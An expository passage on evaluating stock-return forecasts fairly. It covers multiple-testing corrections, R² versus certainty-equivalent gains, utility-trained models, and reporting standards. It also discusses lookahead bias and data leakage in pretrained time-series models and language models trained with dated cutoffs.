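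Estimation noise lowers the R² of forecasts with no predictive power, which helps protect a search across models from picking a lucky winner. Hansen and Timmermann point out that the Clark–West adjustment weakens this protection because it corrects for the noise. Alpha also offers little protection, because the noise does not push it below zero on average. In Guo and Wachter's simulations without predictability, alphas averaged zero, while R² was negative. A search for the highest alpha can therefore find a lucky winner more easily than a search for the highest R².

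Using several metrics gives a worthless model more chances to look good. In the following calculation, a researcher tests 20 worthless models on four metrics, which could be R², certainty-equivalent gain, alpha and directional accuracy. A score counts as good if it passes a one-sided test at the 5% level. All the test statistics are normal with a mean of zero, as they approximately are after the Clark–West adjustment, and any two statistics for the same model have a correlation of 0.75.

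| Correlation between scores of different models | At least one good score, one metric | At least one good score, four metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 51% |

The bottom row is more realistic, because the models forecast the same returns and often use similar predictors. Even there, the researcher has about a 50% chance of finding a worthless model that looks good on at least one metric.

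The simplest correction for multiple testing divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 models and one metric, this raises the one-sided threshold from 1.65 to 2.81. With four metrics there are 80 tests, and the threshold is 3.23. At a threshold of 2.81, the strategy that needed 192 years of data would need 378. This correction is too strict when the scores are correlated, because 20 similar models give fewer than 20 independent chances of a false positive.

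Other methods account for the correlation. Hubrich and West (2008), in *Forecast Evaluation of Small Nested Model Sets*, compare a benchmark with a few larger models that contain it. They compute a Clark–West statistic for each model and test the largest statistic against a threshold for the maximum. For models that do not contain the benchmark, Clark and McCracken recommend bootstrap tests by White and by Peter Hansen. Hansen's test is less sensitive to very bad models in the comparison.

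A researcher may also want to know which models could plausibly be the best. In *The Model Confidence Set*, Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011) construct a set that contains the best model with a chosen level of confidence. The procedure tests whether all the models are equally good, drops the worst if they are not, and repeats the test on the rest. When the data are uninformative, many models remain.

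A researcher can use this method to compare accuracy and utility by running it once with squared errors and once with monthly utility scores. If a model is in both sets, it could be the best by both measures, so the data don't show that the measures favor different models. If the sets have no model in common, the disagreement is hard to attribute to chance. For that conclusion, each set should have 97.5% confidence, which keeps the combined chance of an error below 5%.

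The choice of test period can also create false discoveries. Hansen and Timmermann report that trying many dates for splitting the sample into training and test periods can more than quadruple the false positive rate of a 5% test.

Strategies perform worse out of sample than in a backtest, even without a search over models. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* cites a common rule of thumb that halves in-sample performance. In its own simulation of commodity trading with many signals, a strategy fitted to ten years of data kept 30% of its in-sample Sharpe ratio on average. The loss was larger with more signals and smaller with longer backtests, so no single percentage fits every strategy.

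That calculation covers the overfitting of one model but not the effect of picking the best of several. With 20 years of data, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.22. The best of 20 independent worthless strategies therefore has an expected Sharpe ratio of 0.42 in the test period, close to that of the US stock market, and an expected ratio of zero afterwards.

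## What a fair evaluation reports

### Which measure should decide

An investor who acts on a forecast cares about the result of the decision, so it seems natural to score the forecast by that result. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation*, Granger and Pesaran (1996) proposed judging forecasts by their average realized value to the decision maker. Meteorologists already used decision theory this way, but according to *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it.

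The main argument for MSE is that one forecast can have many users. A pension fund may need the expected return on stocks to project its assets, and a company may need it to estimate the return its shareholders require. Neither is deciding how much stock to hold this month. Investors also differ in their risk aversion, position limits and trading costs, and a researcher can compute MSE without assuming any of these. MSE also depends only on the return forecast and the realized return, while a certainty-equivalent gain also depends on a variance forecast.

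Squared error is certain to rank models as a mean-variance investor would only if conditions such as constant variance and unlimited positions hold. It also gives turbulent months much more weight than that investor does. Under a utility measure, a researcher who is free to choose γ, the position limits and the variance forecast has many ways to make a favorite model win.

Certainty-equivalent gain after costs should be the primary measure when a study claims that investors could have profited. R-squared, preferably the variance-weighted version, is better when the study claims that a variable predicts returns. The study should still report the other measure, because a disagreement between the two is informative.

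### When the training loss matters

The loss minimized in fitting a model can differ from the measure used to evaluate it. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2014) considers the Bregman loss functions, all of which reward forecasting the mean. If the model has the correct form and there is enough data, minimizing any of them gives the same coefficients.

If the model's functional form is wrong, the training loss determines which errors the model makes. In one of Patton's examples, the outcome is the square of a predictor plus noise, but the forecaster fits a straight line. The predictor has a mean and variance of 1. Least squares gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 2. Putting more weight on errors at high forecasts gives −3 and 4, and putting more weight on errors at low forecasts gives 0.75 and 1. Each line fits a different part of the curve. If the true relation were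 a straight line, all three loss functions would give that line.

Estimation noise can also make the ranking of models depend on the loss function. Patton simulated a series that depends on its last five values and compared two forecasts. One came from a correct model re-estimated on the latest 100 observations, and the other was the latest value. The latest value had the lower squared error, but the estimated model did better under some other loss functions for which the mean is also the best forecast.

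If an investor knows each month's variance and has no position limits, forecasting the true expected return both maximizes expected utility and minimizes expected squared error. Training a correct model on unlimited data would therefore produce the same coefficients under either objective, but with a few decades of data and a model that is only roughly right, the coefficients can differ a lot.

Training on utility may not give better results out of sample. It gives priority to the errors that matter to the investor, but Patton points out that a biased method with less estimation noise can still do better in a short sample. For an investor who knows the variance, training on utility amounts to weighting squared errors by the inverse of the variance, so part of any improvement may come from the extra precision that Johnson got by using the same weights in an ordinary regression.

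### Models trained on utility

Jeon and Samarbakhsh, in *The Value of Economic Regularization for Stock Return Predictability*, tested what they call economic regularization on 14 of Welch and Goyal's predictors with data through 2018. They kept the straight-line forecast, a + b·x, but chose a and b to maximize the in-sample certainty-equivalent return of a mean-variance investor. They used the previous month's variance as the variance forecast and 240 months of data for the first forecast. The table shows certainty-equivalent gains over the historical average at a γ of 3. They describe these gains as monthly.

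| | Least squares | Trained on utility |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 predictors | −0.23% | 0.04% |
| Best predictor | 0.65% (net share issuance) | 2.31% (term spread) |
| Worst predictor | −1.22% (cross-sectional premium) | −3.76% (long-term bond yield) |
| Average with Campbell and Thompson's restrictions | −0.15% | 0.75% |

Training on utility raised the average gain by 0.27% and helped for 10 of the 14 predictors. But most of this improvement only offset the losses from least squares, and the average investor did hardly better than with the historical average. The results also became more extreme in both directions. The restrictions on coefficient signs and negative forecasts helped the utility-trained models more, and 12 of the 14 restricted models beat the historical average.

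The fitted values are no longer believable return forecasts. At the average term spread, the average coefficients from utility training imply an excess return of about 2.5% a month, compared with 0.7% from least squares. The pension fund in the earlier example couldn't use the 2.5% figure, even if it led to good positions for this investor.

Some of the reported gains are hard to explain. A gain of 2.31% a month at a γ of 3 would require a monthly R-squared of about 14% if the variance forecasts were right, so the figures may be annual. The advantage over least squares also grows with risk aversion, from 0.27% at a γ of 3 to 1.72% at 5 and 4.66% at 10. Jeon and Samarbakhsh argue that this is natural because their method takes γ into account. But they describe no position limits, and without limits a higher γ shrinks positions and gains in proportion. The advantage should therefore have fallen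 to about 0.16% at a γ of 5 and 0.08% at 10, so something other than the method as described must be affecting these results.

Pettenuzzo and Ravazzolo (2015), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice under Decision-Based Model Combinations*, combined forecasting models based on their investment performance. Each model uses one predictor and produces a probability distribution for the next return. A model tends to get more weight if the portfolio based on its forecasts has done well recently, with each month's performance counting 5% less than the next month's. For an investor with power utility and a risk aversion of 5, the combination had a certainty-equivalent return almost one percentage point a year higher than any rival combination. Letting the coefficients and volatility of the individual models change over time added more than 1.5 points. In this study, the forecasts were also more accurate by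 statistical measures.

The weights depend less on utility than the method's name, "CER-based Density Combination" (CER stands for certainty-equivalent return), suggests. The certainty equivalent of a single known outcome is the outcome itself, so each month's score is that month's portfolio return. An average of these scores includes no penalty for risk, and risk aversion affects the weights only through the size of the positions. The average is also noisy. If the difference between two portfolios' monthly returns has a standard deviation of 2%, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of nearly 4% a year.

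A model trained on one investor's utility may not suit other investors. This matters less for mean-variance investors without limits or costs, because a different γ only rescales their positions. With limits the problem is serious, because an investor who can sell short would bet heavily on the low forecasts that did no harm in Lee and colleagues' tests. A fair evaluation should therefore test the model on investors with other limits and other values of γ. It should also compare the model with a least-squares model that uses inverse-variance weights, to isolate what the utility function adds.

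### Choices to fix before the test

In a fair evaluation, researchers name the primary metric before anyone sees the results, so they can't pick whichever score favors the new model. They need to specify the exact scoring function, because two functions that both reward forecasting the mean can rank the same forecasts differently. Patton compared US inflation forecasts from professional economists and from consumers. The economists did better on squared error, but the consumers did better on another function that also rewards forecasting the mean but penalizes errors in one direction more heavily.

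The primary metric also has to distinguish between models. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found that a common measure of forecast error was almost useless for daily rainfall. About 73% of days were dry, so the median forecast was usually zero. A model with 46 million parameters had the same average scaled error, 0.6398, as a forecast of no rain every day. The certainty-equivalent gain has the same defect when position limits leave the investor with the same position in most months, whichever model they use.

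A fair comparison uses the same assets, months, benchmark and rule for combining errors across assets for every model. Otherwise a model can score better just because its sample omits difficult observations or its benchmark is weaker.

A fair evaluation also reports how many models the researcher tried, including abandoned ones, and which training windows, penalties, portfolio rules and starting dates were tested. Without this information, a reader can't correct for the role of luck in the best result. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 46% of forecasting models could look like the best available if someone chose the right four test datasets.

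### Measuring accuracy

R-squared is easier to interpret next to the MSE, the correlation between forecasts and returns, the average forecast error and the calibration slope. The calibration slope comes from regressing realized returns on the forecasts:

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of returns / standard deviation of forecasts)

A slope of 1 means the forecasts have the right scale. A slope of 0.5 means they are twice as large as they should be, and a slope near zero means they contain little information. If the forecasts are right on average,

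R² = (squared correlation) × (2/slope − 1/slope²)

where R² is measured against the mean of the test returns. R² is therefore negative whenever the slope is positive but below one-half. A correlation of 0.1 with a slope of one-third gives an R² of −3%, which is the case of the forecasts that were three times too large.

Estimating the slope can reveal large errors of scale much more reliably than small ones. With 40 years of monthly returns, a correctly scaled forecast with an R² of 1% has a 95% interval for its slope of about 0.1 to 1.9. If the same forecast is three times too large, the interval is about 0.03 to 0.63. This second interval excludes 1, the slope of a correctly scaled forecast, so it can show that the enlarged forecast has the wrong scale. The first interval includes 1 but is too wide to confirm that the scale is right.

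The variance-weighted R² reveals when a model's accuracy comes mainly from a few turbulent months. If it is much lower than the ordinary R², splitting the results by forecast volatility will usually show why. The evaluation should report the R², certainty-equivalent gain and number of months for each volatility group.

### Measuring what investors gain

A fair evaluation reports the certainty-equivalent gain with and without position limits, because limits can hide forecasts that are too large. Without limits, one value of γ is enough, because the gains at other values can be found by rescaling. With limits, results at several values, such as 2, 5 and 10, show whether the ranking depends on the investor's risk aversion. The share of months at a limit shows how often the limit, rather than the exact forecast, set the position.

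A fair evaluation reports both gross and net gains, along with turnover and the break-even cost. A single assumed cost can be misleading. In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, some strategies still had positive Sharpe ratios after a daily charge of 0.2% on positions, but at 0.4% every strategy in the cost tables had a negative ratio. Readers can compare the break-even cost with what they would pay themselves.

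Every return model needs to use the same variance forecast, or a better variance forecast can be mistaken for a better return forecast. If the new model supplies its own variance forecast, a table that pairs each return forecast with each variance forecast, like the earlier one, separates the two effects.

### Simple rivals and uncertainty

Comparing a model with the historical average shows whether its predictors improve on a constant forecast. A trading strategy can have a good Sharpe ratio just from holding stocks, so it should also be compared with buying and holding the market. A volatility-timing strategy that uses the historical average and the shared variance forecast shows what the investor could earn without any return model. Comparing a complicated model with a momentum rule shows whether it merely reproduces a simple one, as Nagel found for the random-feature strategy. All of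 these benchmarks should be subject to the same limits and costs as the model.

Each difference in accuracy or utility between a forecast and its rival needs a confidence interval, which a block bootstrap can provide. The Clark–West test is a useful addition, but a significant result isn't enough to show that an investor could have used the forecasts. Plots of cumulative gains show whether the results depend on one or two months.

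If training involves randomness, the report should include the spread across runs as well as the average. In one experiment by Meyer and colleagues, extra training data reduced the average error by about 12% across ten runs of the same model. In the best run it reduced the error by 37%, and in two runs it didn't help.

### Test data that a model has already seen

A backtest can also go wrong when the model is pretrained. Such a model learns once from a large collection of data, and researchers then apply it to new series without refitting. A forecast for January 2010 may take only returns through December 2009 as input, but if the model learned from data through 2015, its parameters reflect what happened next. A backtest of a pretrained model therefore has two cutoff dates, one for the input and one for the training data.

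Meyer and colleagues distinguish direct leakage, in which the test series was in the training data, from indirect leakage, in which the training data contained related series from the same period. They traced the use of 401 datasets across 22 published time-series models. Only 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data, so it is hard to compare all the models fairly on old data.

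To measure indirect leakage, a small model was trained to forecast the S&P 500 without seeing that index. One version learned from seven other stock indices through 2019, and the other learned from the same indices through 2020. During the crash in early 2020, the second version's mean absolute error was about 190 index points, compared with 217 for the first. After the beginning of May, their errors were almost identical. Only seven of the 484 training series were stock indices. This is good evidence that indirect leakage can happen, but a single crash gives little idea of its usual size.

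Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect from direct leakage, but they studied rainfall, not returns. They compared Chronos's forecasts for gauges that were in its training data with forecasts for nearby gauges that weren't. After they adjusted for difficulty, any advantage from training on a gauge was less than about 6% of the model's loss. They also added copies of some series to the training data of six models. The advantage became detectable after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, though in one model it wasn't detectable even after 320. Chronos had probably been trained on each day of the rainfall records only about once. The history of a major stock index appears in many more places than one rain gauge's record, so these results don't rule out a larger effect for market forecasts.

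Training on future data can make historical forecasts worse. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used small versions of Chronos and TimesFM trained from scratch on financial data ending in successive years. For each month, they compared the version trained through the previous December with versions whose training data ended one to three years later, using the same input history for each.

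For US stocks, training on later data raised the MSE in 18 of 20 combinations of model and forecast horizon. The median increase was 5.94% of the historical average's MSE, which lowers R² by 5.94 percentage points. When an investor with position limits traded on the one-month forecasts, the median certainty-equivalent return fell by 1.77 percentage points a year. In 13 other countries it fell by 2.14 points, and the models trained on later data did worse in 56 of 65 combinations of country and model.

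Chen and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy with a decomposition. If d is the change in the forecast and e is the error of the original forecast, then

change in MSE = mean of d² − 2 × mean of (d × e)

A change in the right direction can still raise MSE if it is too large. The later versions changed the forecasts considerably, but the changes were too weakly related to the original errors to offset the MSE added by their size.

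It is less clear why the changes were so unhelpful. Moving the training cutoff one year closer to the forecast date lowered the average error by 0.72% of the historical average's MSE, while moving it one year past that date raised the error by 5.65%. One more year is a small part of the training data, and training on the outcome would normally help a model. The effect also depended on the training data, and with global returns the median change was a 1.37% improvement. Testing a model trained on data from after the forecast date is invalid even if its measured performance drops, because no investor could have used the model at the time.

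### How much language models remember

Language models can memorize market events from news articles written afterwards. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama 3.3 a company's name, ticker and a date, and asked whether the stock had risen or fallen that day, allowing "don't know" as an answer. For Kodak on July 29, 2020, when the stock soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 with no news in the prompt.

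Gao and colleagues measure recall as the combined probability the model gives to the answers "up" and "down", and check whether its forecasts from news headlines work better when recall is high. On average, a one-step improvement in the headline signal predicted a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. This relation was about 32% stronger when recall was one standard deviation higher. The test uses only the model's answer probabilities and requires no retraining.

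The extra predictive power disappeared in 2024, after the model's training data ended, which Gao and colleagues take as support for their explanation. But recall also fell almost to zero that year, leaving so little variation that the test could hardly have detected an effect. The pattern before the cutoff is better evidence, though recall may also be higher for companies whose news is more informative.

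Asking a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date is convenient but unreliable. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) tested whether models can follow simpler instructions about the order of events, and its results are discouraging for this approach.

### Models trained only on earlier data

A more reliable solution is to train a separate model for each date. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve language models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They used them to classify about 61,000 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's stock, then bought the stocks with good news and shorted those with bad news. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 when each year's headlines were classified by the model trained through the previous year, and 3.65 when the 2024 model classified all the headlines.

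Most of the performance remained without leakage, but the difference was considerable. In a regression on both signals, the part of the 2024 model's signal not shared with the earlier models also predicted returns. A one-standard-deviation increase in that part came with a next-day return 0.264 percentage points higher. This effect is larger than one would expect from the difference in Sharpe ratios, because the regression isolates the cases in which the models disagreed.

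He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, found only a modest bias with an earlier set of dated models. When they predicted next-day returns from news, their clean model produced a Sharpe ratio comparable to that of leading models. They note that a regression fitted to a language model's output can make up for weaker language skills. Comparing different models also mixes the effect of leakage with differences in size and training, so changing only the cutoff, as Yan and colleagues did, measures leakage more accurately.

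Dated models are usually less capable than the best unrestricted ones, so He, Lv and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), describe the accuracy of a later set as a conservative lower bound on what is predictable without leakage. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, narrowed the gap by training models with up to 4 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The largest averaged 58.1% on seven tests of reasoning and language, compared with 48.9% for an earlier dated model and 69.2% for an unrestricted model of similar size. Portfolios based on the dated models still performed nearly as well as those based on models trained on text from after the forecast dates.

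Another approach is to train on one early period and test on everything after it. *NoLBERT* (2025) uses only text from 1976 to 1995. The narrow window also avoids confusion from older meanings, since "running a program" once usually meant organizing an event. However, the training text becomes more outdated as the test goes on. For numerical forecasts, *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* avoids this problem by training new models from scratch every year on data up to that date.

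Even a model trained only on data available at the forecast date contains some hindsight, because researchers chose its architecture and training method years later. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with published predictors. Testing only on data from after a model's release avoids this hindsight, and Meyer and colleagues recommend a test period that begins after the latest training cutoff of any model in the comparison.

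But such tests are short. For a model whose training data ended in December 2023, only 35 months of test data were available by the end of November 2026. If the difference between two market-timing strategies' monthly returns has a standard deviation of 2%, the standard error of the certainty-equivalent gain is about 4% a year, so almost no gain would be statistically significant. The same period is long enough to test a daily stock-picking strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 3, because the standard error of the ratio is only about 0.6.

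Comparing results before and after the cutoff can also help, but markets change too. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) compares the alphas of AI trading agents in two periods and includes dated models as a control. In the later period, larger dated models performed better, but the largest of the standard models did worse than some smaller ones, which the paper attributes to stronger but misleading memories.

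An evaluation of a pretrained model should give the training cutoff for every part of the system, including any later fine-tuning. If versions with different cutoffs exist, it should report MSE and certainty-equivalent gain for each, since leakage can change both.

### Reading a disagreement

If the confidence intervals are wide, chance alone may explain a disagreement between the scores. Otherwise, the pattern across the scores usually narrows down the cause. "Gain" in the table means the certainty-equivalent gain over the historical average. Several causes can apply at once, so each row includes a check.

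| Pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Negative R², positive Sharpe ratio, negative gain without limits | Forecasts too large | Calibration slope between 0 and 0.5. A slope near zero suggests that the profit comes from holding the market. |
| Negative gain without limits, positive gain with them | Limits correcting oversized forecasts | Try looser limits and count the months at a limit |
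| Good R², small or negative gain | Accuracy concentrated in turbulent months | Variance-weighted R² and results by forecast volatility |
| Low R², large gain with the shared variance forecast | Accuracy concentrated in calm months | The same two checks |
| Large gain only with the model's own variance forecast | Better variance forecast | Combine that variance forecast with the historical average |
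| Positive gross gain, negative net gain | Too much trading | Turnover and break-even cost |
| Positive Sharpe ratio, alpha near zero | Strategy mostly holds the market | Compare with buy-and-hold |
| Positive alpha that disappears when simple rivals join the benchmarks | Model reproduces momentum or volatility timing | Test with altered returns or predictors |
| High directional accuracy, no profit | Market usually rises, or the model misses the large moves | Pesaran–Timmermann test and average profit on large moves |
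| Very negative R², high long-short return across stocks | Right order, wrong level or scale | Rank correlation and calibration slope within each month |
| Good R² and gain before the training cutoff, poor afterwards | Leakage, or a change in the market | Run a version with an earlier cutoff on the same months |
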